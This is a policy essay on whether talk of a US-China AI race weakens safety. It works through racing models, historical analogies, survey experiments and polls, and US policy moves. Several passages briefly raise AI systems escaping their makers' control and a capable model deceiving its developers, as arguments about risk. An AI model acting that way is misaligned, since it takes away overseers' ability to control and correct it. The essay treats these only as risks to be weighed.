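By 1961 US intelligence estimates no longer showed a missile gap, but the United States was already building quickly and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev, now visibly far behind, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference. His successors built long-range missiles until they had more than the Americans. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

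A small example shows how this can happen when neither side wants a race. Suppose each government values the possible outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented, and higher is better):

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 2 | 1 |

Both governments would do best if both held back. But if *p* is the chance that the rival is racing, holding back is worth 3 × (1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2 − *p*, so racing is the better choice when *p* is above one half. A government that wrongly puts the chance at 60 percent will therefore race. Its rival sees this, raises its own estimate and races too, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right.

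The result depends on how much each government values mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, each side would race whatever it believed about the other, so correcting a mistaken belief would not change its choice. A leader who thinks superintelligence would be obedient and decisive may well value racing alone that highly, while one who thinks it might escape its makers' control has much more reason to prefer that neither side races.

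Some evidence suggests that American talk of a race reaches people in China who want restraint. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line, which declares a race for global dominance, made things very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account of one remark, but it matches the step in the example where a rival raises its estimate.

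## Whether talk of a race weakens safety

The conference participant who complained to Samm Sacks in Shanghai thought that American talk of a race was hurting people who argued for guardrails in China. Many researchers think it weakens safety in the United States too. A simple mathematical model gives a reason to expect this, but there is little direct evidence. Polls suggest that most American voters would accept stricter rules even if those rules somewhat reduced the country's lead.

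### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams that are all trying to build the first powerful AI. The race has five rules:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so each bit of extra safety costs it the same amount of speed. The team with the highest score wins.
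4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful, the follower can win by taking fewer precautions. If the leader's safety level is 0.8 and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values a safe win by its rival half as much as its own, the follower can win by setting its safety level just below 0.5. Winning this way is worth almost 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The follower therefore cuts its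 precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

The cutting stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.6. To win, the follower would now have to go below 0.3, which is worth slightly less than 0.3, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It has nothing to gain by racing. In general:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can choose total safety and still win. Across the three cases, the teams' skills stay the same and only their feelings about losing change.

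Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but the follower's enmity sets the limit in this calculation, because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader. If the model is right and the United States is ahead, the danger depends largely on how much China fears an American victory. Trump's remark that AI will have "a winner and a loser" could therefore do harm by increasing that fear in Beijing, even if it doesn't change anyone's mind in Washington.

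The number of teams matters too, as does what they know about one another. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these average risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
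| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing more about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This result depends on teams without that knowledge judging the odds correctly. Americans who believed in the missile gap overestimated the Soviet Union, so knowledge that corrects an exaggerated fear could make a race safer.

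The last quantity is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If teams differ greatly in skill, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins, so few teams will do it. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology mostly determines how much skill matters, though they suggest favouring lines of research where taking risks brings little advantage.

Officials can influence most of these quantities, or at least people's beliefs about them, by what they say.

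| Quantity | What officials might say | Likely effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity | If the rival wins, "it's game over", as Bessent put it | Less safety |
| Lead | China is about to catch up | Less safety, if developers believe it |
| Number of teams | More companies or countries should compete | Usually less safety |
| Information | Here is how American and Chinese models compare | Usually less safety, unless it corrects an exaggerated fear |
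| Advantage from taking risks | Tests and rules are what hold developers back | Less safety, if developers believe it |

Officials could also make a race safer by reducing the enmity between teams or the number of teams. To do this, Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They add that teams could agree to take more precautions than any of them would take alone.

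### From talk of a race to fewer rules

The model describes teams that are already racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking as if one were under way. They argued that both could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious goals, but they looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage countries to work together.

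China's government does not appear to be rushing towards superintelligence. But talk of a race could be dangerous even without a real one, if it leads American officials to weaken their own safety rules to beat an opponent that seems to have a different goal.

Chatham House (2023), a British foreign-policy institute, describes two ways talk of a race could weaken safety. Governments might ignore ethical principles when gaining an advantage seems urgent, or they might keep the principles but treat them as a means of getting ahead. The second is easier to miss because the safety work continues. Bessent defended the June 2026 testing order partly as a way to protect the US lead. An official who values a test only for that reason will drop it once it seems to reduce the lead more than it protects it.

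Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the case for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri asks whether deregulation would make a country safer even if the race is real, without disputing the word "race". He says three assumptions would have to hold for it to do so.

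The first is that the American lead will last. Abiri responds that the gap in test scores between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Such percentages are hard to interpret, as the Arena ratings show, but the later estimates of a lead of four to eight months support him.

The second is that rules slow developers down a lot. Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", the electric-car makers. The claim about Tesla and BYD is too strong, since both also benefited from government support. His better evidence is a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This supports the claim that rules need not hurt competitiveness much, although findings about carmakers and power stations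 may not apply to AI laboratories.

The third is that moving faster without safeguards makes a country more secure overall. Abiri thinks deregulation would make cyberattacks and false information harder to stop in the near term, and later spread the ability to make biological weapons. In the long run, he expects it to remove the tools people would need to control AGI. Beating China would not by itself prevent these harms.

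Believers in a decisive race have a serious reply to Abiri's first point. They argue that once AI systems can do most AI research, the leader's systems will improve themselves faster than anyone else's, and a lead of a few months will keep growing until no rival can resist. They therefore see a short lead today as a reason to hurry. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine".

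But the doctrine also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control of the system, and damage to liberal democracy. For example, a country that expected to lose might attack before its rival finished.

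In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) makes the related objection that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country, so people who say they are racing may be wrong about what they would gain. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner has a 70 percent chance of a disaster that it considers no better than defeat.

### What the model leaves out

Safety can help a product sell in real markets, though in the model it only slows a team down. A bank won't buy an AI system that leaks its customers' account details, and the Pentagon needs weapons that obey orders. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Lane Fox, a British technology entrepreneur, credits decades of testing, regulation and shared learning with making flying the safest way to travel. She thinks aviation shows that strict global standards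 can help an industry advance.

The comparison with airlines is limited because passengers hear about crashes and can avoid an airline that has too many. A company choosing an AI model can test whether it makes mistakes in invoices, but not whether a more capable successor would deceive its developers. Competition will therefore probably reward reliability in everyday use more than precautions against rare or distant disasters.

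A large lead can also let the leader be more cautious. In the model, doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, up to a maximum of 1. Supporters of export controls could use this to argue that if withholding chips from China widens America's lead, American companies can spend more time on testing.

But the leader in the model uses all of its lead for safety, because winning narrowly is as good as winning easily. Trump did the opposite when he postponed the testing order to protect America's lead. A government that wants the largest possible lead will not become more careful as its lead grows. Much of the disagreement about whether racing helps safety is about whether leaders would ever decide they were far enough ahead.

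The model treats safety as a single quantity, so it cannot show rivalry improving some precautions while others get worse. If fear of a rival improves AI security but draws attention away from loss of control, a single number for safety would hide both changes.

The model also doesn't cover when precautions matter most. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) quotes Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who expect the greatest danger just after AI makes something new possible, during a "break-in period" when errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. Intense competition can push states to use a technology before that period is over. If Geist and Lohn are right, a few months of caution matter more at the start than later. Hegseth's demand for new AI models within 30 days of release leaves the military little time to get through the break-in period.

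The teams in the model also have no government to regulate them. If Congress required every American developer to meet the same minimum level of safety, no company would lose ground to an American competitor by complying, though their lead over foreign developers would shrink. The risk described in the model therefore applies most strongly to companies that regulate themselves. A country with a lead of several months can give up some of it to keep competition between its companies from weakening safety.

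### Experiments on messages about AI

Researchers could test whether talk of a race changes people's minds by giving some people a message about the race, giving others none, and comparing their answers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did something close to this in a survey of 2,000 Americans, which the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) published. They ran the survey before most people had used a chatbot, but it remains unusually relevant.

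They assigned people at random to one of four groups. One group read only a short introduction. The other three also read a news article:

- one quoted a national security official and said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China
- one quoted Elon Musk and said an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- one made the same point about war but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people

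Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if it had to give up some advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and the messages did little to change this. The article about staying ahead, which is closest to what officials now say, had no clear effect. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with the statement on military investment by 27 percent. The size of that effect is hard to judge because it is unclear from the text whether the figure means percentage points or a share of the average score.

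Neither result is strong evidence, because the researchers made six comparisons, using three articles and two statements. Even if none of the articles had any real effect, the usual statistical test would find at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time, assuming the comparisons were independent. The Hawking article gave the same warning about war but had no clear effect, which adds to the doubt.

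The failure to detect these effects is also only weak evidence that race talk is harmless. Each group had about 500 people, so an article that changed the answers of five people in a hundred could easily have gone unnoticed. The introduction, which every group read, said that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Even the comparison group had therefore read about a race, and the experiment measured only the effect of reading a little more. The questions also covered weapons and cooperation, not safety rules for companies.

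In a newer experiment, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative information about AI's effect on the environment. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results they like. Positive messages made people more optimistic about AI's environmental impact, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

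This is more relevant to the description of AI as an industrial revolution than to the race. If good news about the environment can reduce support for rules, promises of wealth and cures might too. But people may react differently to news about energy use than to a politician's prediction of a new industrial revolution.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries that included a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented policies with randomly varied features to show which features matter to them. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred the government, rather than companies, to be in charge of AI rules, which is at odds with Trump's praise of "self-policing". Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, while political ideology made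 no clear difference.

None of these experiments tests whether calling AI a race makes people less willing to require safety tests. Researchers could easily design such a test. They could show one group Trump's remarks about winning and another a neutral description of AI, then ask both whether companies should have to delay a dangerous model by three months. They would need a few thousand people, and a second survey some weeks later to see whether any effect lasted.

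### When pollsters make people choose

Polls can show whether people accept the main conclusion of race talk, though not what that talk causes. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

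The firm had asked 2,299 voters a similar question in March 2025 and also found that most favored stricter rules, even if those rules made American companies less competitive. Most voters surveyed wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress too. They appear to want both safety and the lead, and to put safety first when a pollster makes them choose.

Other polls found similar results, though some of their sponsors had an interest in the answer. TIME reported on a June 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours a more cautious path. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements". Another 23 percent wanted the United States to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China,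 survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members worry about AI taking their work. The poll found more support for guardrails than for the view that America must lead China in technology.

Survey questions like these may exaggerate the public's caution. It is easy to support "stricter rules" without being told what the rules are or what losing the lead would mean. Someone who picks safety in a survey might choose differently after a Chinese AI system shut down an American port. The AI Policy Institute's question also offered only a choice between preventing dangerous systems and racing at full speed, with no option for people who wanted something in between.

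Officials find more support in surveys that ask only about leadership. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public and the White House's AI Action Plan agree on the importance of staying ahead, "at least for now". But people can want the US to lead and still use Chinese AI. RAND notes that Americans made the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025.

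Support for leadership is lower in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), where 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Although officials keep telling Americans that their country leads, Pew found that they were three times as likely to say China was more advanced in AI as to say the United States was, though many were unsure. If most people with an opinion think their country is already behind, and a majority of voters still want stricter rules, then fear of losing does not automatically turn people against safety.

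### From public opinion to policy

Race talk can affect policy without persuading the public. In June, September and November 2025, the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a research group that campaigns for safeguards for children, surveyed 1,000, 2,000 and 1,000 voters about overriding state AI laws. It reports "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" each time. Trump signed his order against state AI laws that December anyway. Public opposition may have mattered more in the Senate, which had rejected the ten-year moratorium in July, but a president can issue an order without majority support.

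A small number of advisers can be enough to persuade officials to race. Transformer traces how, after ChatGPT's release, Washington policy specialists came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Combined with rivalry with China, these ideas led officials to conclude that America had to do everything it could to build AGI first. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

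Companies supplied some of the language too. In its advice on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", according to Abiri. This makes cause and effect hard to separate. A company or politician who already dislikes regulation has good reason to talk about China, because it sounds better than talking about profits. If that is mostly what happened, the talk of a race reflected existing opposition to regulation, and the same rules would have fallen with some other justification.

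Official statements about AI can also have very little effect. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 sets of ethics guidelines and concluded that they mostly did not change decisions in the field. Talk about winning may change just as little unless officials attach money, deadlines or orders to it, as they did in the Pentagon's strategy.

Trump's May 2026 postponement of the testing order is the best single piece of evidence that race talk weakened a safety measure. He gave America's lead as his reason, then signed a version with a shorter review than some drafts had proposed. But technology executives were also lobbying against the order, so nobody outside the White House can tell how much of the change was due to the race.

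A government can believe it is in a race and still impose safety rules. Biden's officials, like Trump's, wanted to stay ahead of China, yet Biden required companies to report their safety tests, a requirement that Trump revoked. Comparing the two administrations cannot isolate the effect of race talk, because they differed in many other ways, including their party, their donors and their general view of regulation.
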